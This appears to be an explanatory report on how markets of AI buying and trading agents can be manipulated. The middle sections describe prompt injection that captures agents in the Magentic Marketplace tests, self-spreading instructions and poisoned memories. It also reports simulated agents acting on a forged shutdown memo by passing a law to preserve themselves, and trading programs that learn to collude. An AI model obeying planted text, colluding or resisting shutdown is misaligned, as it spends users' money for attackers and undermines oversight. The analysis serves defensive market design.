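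An entry fee for each account is simpler, but it has to be high enough to remove the profit from cheating. In the Lemon Market, that could mean a fee of $168,000–224,000. An honest dealer who earned $2,000 per car would need to sell 84 cars to recover even the lower amount.

Differences in wealth make the fee harder to set. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn about 1 point in each, and a wealthy player minds losing a given sum only one hundredth as much as a poor one. A wealthy player who cheats gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of needing a new name. The fee deters this player only if 0.9 × 0.01 × fee is greater than 1, so it must be above 111. That is eleven times what a poor player can expect to earn in the market, and a much smaller fee would already keep out poor honest players. Sharing the fees among participants would reduce the problem,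 but those who plan only a short stay would still lose.

A deposit can be much smaller than a fee if the platform confiscates it after the first fraud it can prove. If the platform catches every fraud, the deposit only has to exceed $28,000, the extra profit from one false sale. If it catches only half, the deceiver makes two false sales on average before it loses the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed $56,000. Honest sellers get the deposit back and lose only the interest, which at 5% is $2,800 a year on $56,000. But deposits, unlike fees, require somebody to judge whether a car was worse than its description. They also give saboteurs a new way to hurt honest sellers, who would lose their deposits if a false complaint succeeded.

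Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one certified name per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity and certifies the name. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets it do this without learning the name. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary sees the applicant's signature on the outside, confirms that this person has no certified name yet, and signs the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the hidden letter, which contains the new name. Anyone can still trade under an uncertified name, but others will treat it with suspicion.

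With such names, the market can trust honest newcomers from the start, since a cheat can't pose as one. A permanent name doesn't require permanent punishment, because the mild rule in Friedman and Resnick's model punishes a cheat for only one round. The weak point is the initial check, because a deceiver can persuade or pay other people to obtain names for it, although this takes more effort or money than opening an email account.

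For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, because one owner can start any number of agents. Identity standards for agents don't necessarily provide this. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard that includes identity checks for agents and had seen little use by early 2026. Proving which agent sent a message does not show whether two agents have the same owner. Douceur complained in 2002 that most research on electronic identities dealt with forgery and paid little attention to whether two identities belonged to different people.

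Identity checks also put people off. Friedman and Resnick recount how an impostor fooled an online support group for parents of premature babies. The group then asked its members to prove who they were, and the suspicion drove some newcomers away. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that platforms often want as many users as possible, so they will be reluctant to adopt measures that discourage users.

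A platform can reduce the burden by checking only the identities that affect the result. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes looking at the bids before deciding whom to check. In the auction for two goods, the platform would need to check only whether the two winners are different people, so the rival would not have to prove anything. If the winners are the same person, the platform would discard one of the bids.

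How much a market needs to check identity depends on what its other rules already protect. If a mediator cancels one-sided trades, traders can safely exchange goods with strangers, at least as far as delivery is concerned, and a cheat gains nothing by taking a new name. Ratings, bans and cut links penalise a name, so a cheat can escape them by taking a new one. Ng and Shen tested all three against cheats who could not change names, so their results probably overstate how well these rules would work in a market where cheats can easily do so.

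## What happens when the attack takes over the buying agents?

Mediators, deposits and identity checks protect a buyer from a seller who breaks a promise. They rely on the buyer's agent trying to get a good deal for its user. An attacker can change that by inserting an instruction into text the agent reads. The agent is then captured, meaning that it still has its user's money and permissions but uses them for the attacker.

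An honest agent that finds Alice Babel the right meal for $10 leaves her $12 better off. If a captured agent instead pays $10 to a restaurant without the outdoor seating and live music she wanted, she loses the $10. A mediator that guarantees delivery would not prevent this loss. Both agents would delegate to it, it would exchange the money and food as agreed, and the cancel clause would not apply because nobody had withheld anything.

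Signatures don't help either, because a captured agent's signature is as valid as any other. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, the two agents sign a cryptographic proof of their agreement before the payment goes into escrow. In their survey, Mao and colleagues looked for chains of failure by pairing the layers of agent payment systems, such as reasoning, custody and settlement, and asking whether an attacker who broke into one layer could do harm in another while bypassing its defences. Prompt injection can do this because it corrupts only the agent's reasoning, so the payment system correctly carries out an order that the user never wanted.

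Capture is also harder to spot afterwards. A defection shows up in the ledger as a missing delivery, but a captured purchase looks like any other completed sale and may even improve the seller's record. A spending limit still works because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, though a limit of $15 per order would not have stopped Alice from losing $10.

### Six ways to describe a restaurant

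*Magentic Marketplace*, the simulation that Bansal and colleagues published at Microsoft in October 2025, tests how easily a seller's description can capture a buyer. Its larger version has 100 customer agents and 300 businesses, its smaller one 33 and 99, and the researchers ran each experiment five times. Each customer wants one to three items plus one or two extras such as parking, and the customer's agent has instructions to maximise

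utility = value × fit − price.

As in the scoring of Alice's meal, fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. In an honest market, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare when the search returned only the three best matches.

For the manipulation tests, Bansal and colleagues wrote business descriptions of six kinds:

- an honest description, as a control
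- false authority, with invented awards and certificates
- false popularity, with invented reviews and customer numbers
- fear, with invented dangers at rival businesses
- basic injection, a text that poses as a system command to choose this business
- strong injection, which adds an air of emergency and invented scandals about competitors

The researchers then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business. The number depended mostly on which model ran the buying agent.

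| Buyer's model | Effect of false claims | Effect of injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Strong version diverted some payments |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | More payments to the manipulator | Often diverted all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell |

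GPT-OSS-20B and the two Qwen models are small open models. Qwen3-14B often failed to complete a payment at all, which makes an agent hard to steal from but also useless as a buyer. For Gemini, the mean payment under strong injection fell to 1.6 out of 3 in the restaurant market. This figure probably counts payments to the honest restaurants, because Bansal and colleagues write in a summary on Microsoft's website that the attack affected payments to the unmanipulated businesses. Gemini therefore mostly resisted false claims about a restaurant but sometimes obeyed text that looked like a command, so resistance to false claims doesn't guarantee resistance to injection.

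These tests are small, with three payments in each of five runs, or 15 purchases for each model, market and type of description. If a particular attack succeeded 5% of the time, a model would still have a 46% chance of making all 15 purchases without a mistake. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack from both restaurants and contractors, so a high average failure rate is unlikely, but it could still be moderately vulnerable to one particular text.

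The counts also measure where the money went, not what customers lost. If the manipulative restaurant had met Alice's request at $10, she would still have been $12 better off, and only its honest rivals would have suffered. Over time, though, restaurants have little reason to compete on food or price if injected text determines who gets paid.

### The first offer and the long list

Buyers also made poor choices when nobody deceived them. In the test behind the 10- to 30-fold advantage for fast sellers, agents chose the first proposal in 60–100% of cases, depending on the model, and the third almost never. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every manipulation, chose the first proposal 93.3% of the time in one market. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference for the first proposal when hiring contractors, but it still chose the first in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

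The exact ratios are imprecise because each percentage probably comes from only 15 choices, since all of them are multiples of one fifteenth. If a single agent had chosen the third offer instead of the first, Sonnet's ratio would have dropped from 14 to 1 to 6.5 to 1. But the bias itself is hard to dismiss as chance. If agents had picked at random among three offers, the first would have received 12 or more of 15 choices only about once in 3,500 tests.

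Taking the first offer does no harm when all offers are equally good. But suppose three restaurants that match the request charge $8, $10 and $12 and reply in random order. An agent that always accepts the first reply pays $10 on average, $2 more than it needs to. If the $12 restaurant always replies first because it has the fastest software, it wins every order without making any false claims. The stronger models showed almost no preference for the business at the top of a list of search results, so a market could probably weaken the bias toward first offers by holding all proposals until a deadline and then showing them together.

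Longer lists of search results also reduced consumer welfare, even though they should have made a good match easier to find. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 and 4.3% with GPT-4o. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini contacted all of them, but welfare still fell from about 1,700 to 1,350.

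Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists and the first-offer bias reinforce each other. An agent that writes to many unsuitable restaurants fills its working text with irrelevant conversation, and an unsuitable restaurant is more likely to reply first. If they are right, a saboteur could harm customers just by flooding the market with accurate listings that don't meet their needs. A filter for lies or commands would not catch these listings. Nobody has tested this attack on the marketplace.

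Bansal and colleagues also did not test what happens when any attack continues over time. They describe their market as static, meaning that the agents and rules did not change in response to earlier purchases. Attackers didn't rewrite descriptions that had failed, and customers didn't learn to avoid restaurants that had disappointed them. The results therefore show how well a fixed manipulation works on agents without experience. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

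### One hundred buyers on the same model

A low capture rate can do minor or severe harm, depending on whether the buyers fail separately or together. Suppose 100 buyers each place an order like Alice's, and a planted instruction has a 5% chance of capturing any one of them. Without the attack, they gain 100 × $12 = $1,200. With it, five are captured on average, and their total gain falls to 95 × $12 − 5 × $10 = $1,090, about 9% less.

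If buyers are captured independently, the daily total rarely strays far from $1,090. If they all run on one model and react identically, either all of them are captured or none are. Together they gain $1,200 on 95 days out of 100 and lose $1,000 on each of the other five. The average is still $1,090, so it doesn't distinguish this market from the first. The table adds a third case, in which five different models serve 20 buyers each, and the buyers on any one model are either all captured or all unaffected.

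| How buyers fail | Nobody captured | 20 or more captured | All 100 captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | Less than one in a million | Practically never |
| In five blocks of 20 | 77% | 23% | One in 3.2 million |
| All or nothing | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Real buyers will fall somewhere between independence and perfect agreement. If ρ is the correlation between any two buyers' failures, from 0 for none to 1 for all-or-nothing, then the number captured has a standard deviation of

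√(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]),

where n is the number of buyers and p the chance of capture. For 100 buyers and a 5% chance, this gives 2.2 buyers when ρ is 0, 7.2 when it is 0.1 and 21.8 when it is 1. Even a weak correlation more than triples the spread. It also takes away the safety of large numbers. With independent failures, the captured share settles ever closer to 5% as the market grows, but with ρ at 0.1 its standard deviation never falls below about seven percentage points.

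A shared model also makes the attacker's work easier. If each of 20 different texts has an independent 5% chance of working on the model, there is a 64% chance that at least one works, and that text then works on every agent using the model. An attacker with access to the same model can also test texts in private and post only one that works.

Some evidence suggests that whether a buyer is captured depends on its model. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, injection often diverted every payment from buyers running GPT-4o and almost none from those running Sonnet 4.5, so a capture rate of 5% might mean that five buyers in 100 use a weak model and the rest are nearly safe. *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, a blog post about a more recent study of agents that pass on harmful ideas, reports that a text that takes over one model often fails on another. But two buyers on the same model may not fail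 together, because they read different conversations and the model's replies are partly random. Nobody seems to have measured ρ in a market.

Mixing models prevents the worst outcome, but it may raise the average loss. If one model in five obeys a manipulative text, an evenly mixed market loses a fifth of its buyers to that text every time, while a market using only one of the other four models loses none. The case for mixing is that nobody knows which model will obey the next text.

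### Instructions that travel

One captured agent can also lead to a market-wide failure by passing on the attacker's text. To spread this way, the text has to make the agent both act for the attacker and repeat the text to others. Suppose an attack captures 5 of the 100 buyers, each captured agent writes to 10 others, and each message has a 5% chance of capturing its reader. Each captured agent then captures 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 others on average. The first five capture 2.5 more, those capture 1.25, and the total levels off at about 10.

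If each captured agent instead writes to 30 others, it captures 1.5 on average, and the attack keeps spreading. In a standard epidemic model, it would reach roughly 60 of the 100 agents before it stopped. The attack dies out if each captured agent captures fewer than one other on average. A market can keep the average below one by limiting how many strangers an agent may write to, even if agents get no better at recognising an attack. In *Magentic Marketplace*, buyers search for businesses and write to them, so an instruction would have to pass through a seller's agent to get from one buyer to another. Bansal and colleagues did not test that path.

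Experiments outside markets suggest that the links between agents limit how far an attack spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates assistants that work for different people and read each other's files. Most of its simulated worlds have at most 12 assistants, but three larger ones have 30, with about 190 tasks spread over 60 time steps. Each larger world began with three infected files, held by assistants far apart in the sharing network. In 12 runs, the infection stopped spreading only when it had reached every assistant or had no uninfected one within reach, which took 51 to 55 steps. It needed connections between only 77 to 148 of the 870 possible pairs of writer and reader. The researchers ran each model only once per world and treat these runs as descriptive.

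Instructions can also weaken as agents repeat them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on an experiment with five models in which 63% of 2,250 attempts succeeded from start to finish. However, instructions that spread by language alone lost their meaning along the way and spread only three steps on average.

Agents may do more than repeat what they have read. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), the study behind the blog post *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other*, some agents wrote small programs to copy the idea into shared files, and others changed settings so that the idea would return. An agent ran a command to contact an outside address in only 1 of 20 trials. According to the blog post, simple warnings were an effective defence. The researchers consider the danger real but limited for now, and they expect it to grow as agents gain more control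 over their prompts and long-term memories.

Such warnings protect individual agents, but testing agents one by one reveals little about how far a failure will spread, as Microsoft Research concluded after searching for weaknesses in a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. It also reports that failures spread quickly in its own early marketplace experiments, though Bansal and colleagues' published results don't measure this. *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), likewise treats the viral spread of instructions as a weakness of the whole system that repairs to single agents can't remove. A supervising agent isn't a complete answer, because it reads much of the same text and an attacker may persuade it too.

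### What newer models do with a stored instruction

Nobody appears to have run the restaurant tests on the models of 2026. Experiments in other settings suggest that newer models recognise many attacks but don't always remove them. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep notes between sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 spotted an injected preference for a brand and refused to follow it, but left the text in its memory for later sessions. A shopping agent that did the same would have to refuse the seller's text again each time.

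A single stored instruction can affect many later conversations, as *Hidden in Memory* (2026) also found. If several people share an agent, the instruction can affect users who had no contact with the attacker. Researchers at Princeton University describe this danger for Eliza, an agent that handles cryptocurrency for users on several platforms. A malicious user gives Eliza a false rule about where to send money, and Eliza stores it. Days later, another user requests an ordinary payment, and Eliza sends the money to the attacker. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this, but it would not stop attacks that arrive through messages.

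An agent also needs to do more than refuse injected commands. Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and access to a live chat server for two weeks, while twenty researchers made ordinary requests or tried to mislead them. One agent refused more than 14 variants of an injected instruction but still failed in other ways.

The longest of these tests ran in simulated towns. The AI startup Emergence released the results as *Emergence World 2* in September 2026. Barkley's Bloomberg article, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (2026), described seven towns, each run by a different model. An eighth had a mixed population, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. Each town had ten agents, and most towns ran for 16 days. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The agents worked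 for a digital currency, voted on laws and kept long-term memories. The researchers examined how the agents responded to attacks but did not measure gains from trade, so this was not a market experiment.

The first attack came in three waves between days 4 and 7. Agents received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that seemed to come from a fellow resident, and finally a message that contained the harmful instructions directly. The town run by Grok 4.3 had already failed because all its agents had run out of energy. In the other seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned their neighbours, but some kept interacting with the harmful content, and in several cases they saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried the malicious link again.

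The experiment shows that such relapses can happen with recent models, even after a correct warning. It can't show how often, because this is a single case and Emergence ran each town only once. Techno-Science, a science news site, points out that a check right after the attack could have suggested that the problem was solved. In a market, a stored payment address could likewise cause harm later, after the attacker's listing had disappeared.

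The mixed town is only ambiguous evidence that a variety of models protects the group. Some agents that had carried out dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted actions a day among copies of themselves almost stopped when they lived with other models. But Grok's agents committed violent or unlawful acts more often than the others, even in the mixed town.

False information also spread through the towns, as instructions had. On day 10, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, which claimed that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the town itself. No town's agents checked the claim before they began acting on it. Within 78 minutes, Gemini's town had passed a law to preserve its legacy. Several agents in DeepSeek's town investigated the memo and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false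 version kept circulating. Claude's agents took two days to deny the claim publicly, and by then they had formed further beliefs based on the invented threat.

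## Does the damage grow when the attack goes on?

A long attack gives both sides more chances to learn. Honest agents can learn whom to avoid, as Ng and Shen's barter traders did within 10 to 20 rounds of each new group's arrival. But an attacker can study how its victims learn and shape their experiences to mislead them. For example, a seller might treat a buyer well for months, then raise its prices once the buyer relies on it. Some harm can also appear late even if neither side learns anything, as when an agent acts on an instruction it stored days earlier.

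### Learning without regret

Game theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is the most it could have gained by repeating one action in every round, minus what it actually gained. If a buyer gained $900 over 100 rounds and could have gained at most $1,000 by always going to the same shop, its regret is $100, or $1 a round. A learning rule is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other side does.

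Many common no-regret rules have a weakness against a persistent attacker. They almost always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far, so high payoffs from long ago can outweigh recent low ones. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) calls such rules mean-based and shows how a seller can exploit them.

In a version of their example with dollar amounts, one of four buyers, chosen at random, visits a seller each round. The item is worth $25 to two of them, $50 to the third and $100 to the fourth. If the seller sticks to one price, it can earn at most $25 a round on average. Instead, it lets each buyer stay out or buy at a price the buyer learns only afterwards. The item is free for 600 rounds and then costs $100 for the next 600.

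| Rounds | Price | Who buys | Seller's revenue per round | Buyers' gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–600 | $0 | Everyone | $0 | $50.00 |
| 601–800 | $100 | Everyone | $100 | −$50.00 |
| 801–1,200 | $100 | The $50 and $100 buyers | $50 | −$12.50 |

For a $25 buyer, one purchase at $100 uses up the gains from three free ones, so the two $25 buyers stop after 200 expensive rounds. The $50 buyer loses as much on each expensive purchase as it gained on each free one, so it keeps overpaying until the end. The seller earns an average of $33.33 a round, a third more than with a fixed price.

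The buyers' losses shrink after round 800, but only because two of them have stopped taking part. More time to learn doesn't help the buyers, because if the seller stretches the scheme to 12,000 rounds, every phase becomes ten times as long and the amounts per round stay the same. The $50 buyer ends with a total of zero and no regret, since it would also have earned nothing by staying out. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller who offers more options can take almost all of the $50 the item is worth on average, without knowing how much each buyer values it.

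Braverman and colleagues point out that these buyers look irrational only to someone who knows the seller's plan. A buyer that sees the price jump can't tell whether the new price will last. A rule against ever bidding more than the item is worth helps only partly, because in the same example a seller can still earn $29.17 a round from buyers who follow it.

The researchers also describe a better learning rule, in which a buyer compares its results with what it would have earned by acting like a buyer with a lower value. The $50 buyer would then learn that it should have stopped when the $25 buyers did. Against such buyers, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the ordinary fixed price.

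### A stricter kind of regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended this work to other two-player games. They compare the attacker's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what an attacker could earn by announcing a strategy and sticking to it while the learner chooses its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an attacker can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner. Whether it can earn more depends on the learning rule.

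The table shows a game from their paper, with 0.1 in place of a very small reward. The attacker's points come first.

| Attacker's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker profits only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner does better with Middle than with Right. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its losses from Top are at least as large as its gains from Bottom. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

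Against a mean-based learner, the attacker can play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first 500 rounds, Left has a total of 50 points, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner is playing Left. Left then loses 1 point a round, and after 50 rounds the learner switches to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total takes all the remaining rounds to recover. For the last 450 rounds, the attacker gets 2 points a round while the learner gets 0 instead of the 1 it could have had by playing Middle.

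The learner ends with 0 points and no regret, because no single action would have earned it more over the whole game. But it would have gained 450 points if it had played Middle every time it played Right. The gain from replacing one action with another in this way is called swap regret, and some learning rules keep it close to zero too.

Deng and colleagues prove that a learner with no swap regret limits the attacker to the Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance. In the rounds where the learner takes a given action, that action must be close to the best reply to the attacker's average play over those rounds. The attacker therefore earns hardly more in those rounds than it would have by announcing that average in advance.

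A long memory also makes the attack harder to repeat. After the first 1,000 rounds, Left is 450 points behind and gains only 0.1 points each time the attacker plays Top. The attacker must therefore play Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 points in each, before the learner will return to Left. As a result, the attacker benefits from a second attack only if it continues past round 10,000. But if the learner's owner deletes its records every 1,000 rounds, perhaps when installing a new model, the attacker can repeat the same short attack each time.

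These results imply a limit on what a patient attacker can take. A trader that can refuse to trade always has an action worth 0, so a no-regret rule keeps its average result from staying far below 0. An exploited trader loses the gains from trade, but in the long run it loses hardly any of the money it started with. Deng and colleagues also show that any no-regret rule holds an attacker to the Stackelberg value when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A pure saboteur is in this position, so only attackers with some other goal, such as swindlers, make extra profit by being patient.

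Finding the best scheme may also be difficult. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) links the task to a computing problem with no known efficient general solution. This difficulty gives limited protection, because an attacker needs only a profitable scheme, and in the game above a single switch at half-time was enough to profit.

None of this work tested language models, which do not explicitly follow such rules. An agent that judges partners only by their lifetime record would have a similar weakness. The log of recent rounds in Ng and Shen's market should reduce it.

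Attackers may also have to weaken an attack to keep it hidden. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes Wang and Wellman's study of spoofing, in which a trader misleads others with orders it doesn't intend to carry out. As detectors improved, the spoofer could adapt to avoid them, but its orders then misled other traders less.

### How long does a false price last?

Traders also learn from prices. If somebody pushes a price away from its proper level, others may correct it for profit or mistake the change for new information.

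*Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment in which some traders earned more when the price was higher. Prices were still as accurate as in markets without these manipulators, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found longer-lasting effects outside the laboratory. They studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events and the price of a bet estimates the event's probability. They randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by 5 percentage points, lowered by 5 points or left alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

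The effect on prices was still visible after 60 days. Prices moved back towards their old level fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that. Each push cost at most 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2 in donations to charity, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets where it would have cost more. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

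Their model helps explain why the correction is incomplete. It has 11 traders, whose estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the price starts at 50%. After an outsider pushes it to 55%, the traders adjust their bets, but the price falls back only to about 53%. They are cautious and have limited money, so they don't bet enough to remove the whole error. They correct less of the error if they also move their estimates towards the price, and none of it if they adopt the price as their estimate.

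In the experiment, false prices faded more in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on Metaculus, another forecasting site. The average market had only 27 traders when Rasooly and Rozzi placed their bet, so these results may not apply to large exchanges.

The two experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. Rasooly and Rozzi argue that laboratory studies contain too few markets to detect modest effects. The effect of their own manipulation may have lasted because it was small enough to look plausible, whereas traders might have done more to correct a 40-point jump.

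Neither experiment shows what happens when somebody keeps pushing a live market for weeks. Suppose a manipulator adds 5 points of error each day and other traders remove 40% of the total error before the next push. The error then levels off at 12.5 points, because at that size the traders remove 5 points a day, as much as the manipulator adds. If they instead treat each false price as correct, the error grows by 5 points a day until the price nears its limit or the manipulator runs out of money.

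A false price doesn't have to last if the manipulator is paid according to the price at one moment. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that researchers found unusual trading in bitcoin itself just as five-minute bitcoin contracts settled on the prediction market Polymarket. The researchers attribute this trading to manipulation for profit. Contracts that settle every five minutes give a manipulator 288 chances a day, and each false price can disappear before the next contract settles.

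The fear of manipulation can also do damage. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers relied less on the information in prices when manipulators were in the market. Suspicion led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating.

### AI traders and false signals

These price experiments tested mainly people. Automated programs make a large share of the trades on Manifold, but Rasooly and Rozzi did not study how AI agents respond to a false price. *TraderBench* gave AI agents manipulated price data directly. The agents traded cryptocurrencies in a simulation based on historical prices, under four conditions:

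- Baseline uses the real prices.
- Noisy adds random price errors of about 2% and occasional jumps in trading volume.
- Meta adds altered trends and false breakouts, which are price moves that look like the start of a trend.
- Adversarial adds false signals aimed at popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

The researchers scored each agent out of 100 on its returns, its returns relative to risk, its share of winning trades and its largest loss. They count 13 models, including a version of Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning. The table gives each model's baseline score and how many points it changed under each of the other three conditions.

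| Model | Baseline score | Change under Noisy | Change under Meta | Change under Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.7 | −28.5 | −9.1 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.9 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.8 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | −0.4 | +7.0 | +6.0 |
| Eight others | 32.7 to 33.3 | −1.3 to +0.9 | −0.2 to +0.6 | −1.2 to +1.4 |

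Eight models scored about 33 whatever the researchers did to the prices, probably because they hardly traded, or bought once and held on. This is a plausible guess that the researchers base on the flat scores. If they are right, these agents avoided manipulation by making few trades. They also scored about 14 points less than the three steadiest active models.

Among the active models, only Gemma did worse under the adversarial condition than at baseline. It lost 28.5 points to random noise but only 7.5 to the targeted false signals, so damage does not rise steadily across the four conditions. Each model ran only once, on six trading tasks, and their ranking might change in a second run. More importantly, no attacker watched the agents and adjusted its signals, so the test can't show whether damage grows over time.

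Newer models can react strongly to a single lie. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash a fake headline about a company whose shares the models held. All three sold everything. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, and one headline caused a crash in every run because the sell orders all arrived at almost the same time.

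The pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in 300 of these headline runs. Automatic halts that didn't depend on a model's decision removed the effect, and so did hard loss limits outside the model. In this case, most of the damage came from the first strike, before either side had time to learn.

### Leading trend followers into a bubble

An attacker can manipulate a market without fake news if it can predict how other traders will respond to prices. Trend followers, which economists call positive-feedback investors, buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language models trade in a similar way, giving the most weight to recent prices and expecting price movements to continue. The models also trade in line with their expectations much more closely than many human investors do.

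An example shows how speculators can profit from this. Suppose a share is worth $100, and each share bought raises the price by $1 while each share sold lowers it by $1. The table shows one cycle.

| Step | Price moves | Average price of the trades |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 10 shares | $100 to $110 | $105 |
| Trend followers buy 10 | $110 to $120 | $115 |
| Speculators sell 10 | $120 to $110 | $115 |
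| Trend followers sell 10 | $110 to $100 | $105 |

The speculators gain $10 a share, or $100 in total, and the trend followers lose the same amount. The price is then back at $100 and nobody holds any shares, so the speculators can start again. As long as the trend followers keep the same rule, they lose another $100 in every cycle.

If two speculators hold five shares each, the one who sells first gets a better price. So each is tempted to sell before the other, which could end the bubble early. Economists have long wondered whether trading programs could hold off selling without an agreement.

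Dou and Goldstein, finance professors at the Wharton School, study this possibility with their co-author Ji. Their earlier paper, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated speculators that learned by trial and error. The programs came to earn more than they would have in normal competition, although they never communicated and nobody had told them to cooperate.

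According to slides that Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, this collusion can arise in two ways. When prices contain little noise, the programs respond to suspicious price movements in a way that discourages rivals from competing harder. When prices are very noisy, the programs drop competitive strategies too readily after bad results. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make it harder to trade without moving the price and make prices less informative.

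Their later paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds trend followers to the market. It also includes arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against false prices, and a few better-informed speculators, who consider how a trade today will change the market they face tomorrow. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in October.

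The speculators in this model can learn to buy aggressively together, which creates a bubble, and then sell together, which causes a sudden fall. They can also do the reverse and drive prices too low. Prices become more volatile and the market more fragile. Longer planning therefore helps the manipulators, while the trend followers keep reacting to price movements the manipulators created.

The Wharton results come from simulations of Q-learning, in which a program updates its estimate of how much each action earns in each situation. Language models may behave differently. *Ex Machina* compares both kinds of AI as investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund before others do. The Q-learning programs coordinated but withdrew too early. The language models came closer to the theory's predictions, but their differing beliefs made coordination harder. Several language models might therefore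 struggle to build a bubble together, though this experiment did not test that.

Attackers in real markets also have far fewer chances to practise than programs in a simulation. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) trains a program on a limited sample of trades and compares its strategy with one known to be the best. The researchers conclude that learning programs can exploit the way large trades move prices, and warn that a program rewarded only for profit may begin to manipulate a market without anyone intending it.

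Such manipulation is hard to recognise from individual trades. In the example, the speculators bought a rising share and later sold it, as many honest investors do. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) also finds that learning agents can amplify the effect of trend followers, and argues that regulators need statistics that track how price changes follow one another.

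## Can a market of AI agents collapse without an attacker?

Trend followers in a bubble lose money because somebody has learned to lead them, but traders can also ruin a market without anyone leading them. In The Crash, a market of competing firms created by Karten and colleagues, every firm is only trying to sell its goods. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, 87% of them went bankrupt.

### A price war, day by day

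Five firms sell the same good to 50 consumers for 365 days. Each day, a firm sets its price and decides how many units to buy at $1 each. It sees what some of its rivals charged the day before, along with its own last three days. About 30 consumers shop on an average day. Each looks at one, three or five randomly chosen firms, depending on the experiment, and buys from the cheapest. A firm's daily profit is

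profit = price × units sold − unit cost × units bought − overhead − tax rate × cash.

With overhead at $2 a day and a 5% tax on cash, each of five firms charging $2 sells six units and earns $4 a day before tax. Its cash settles at $80, where the tax is also $4, so no firm can build up much of a reserve.

If prices fall to $0.90, a firm with $80 that buys and sells six units loses $6.60 that day (5.40 − 6 − 2 − 4 = −6.60). If prices stay there, it runs out of money on day 19.

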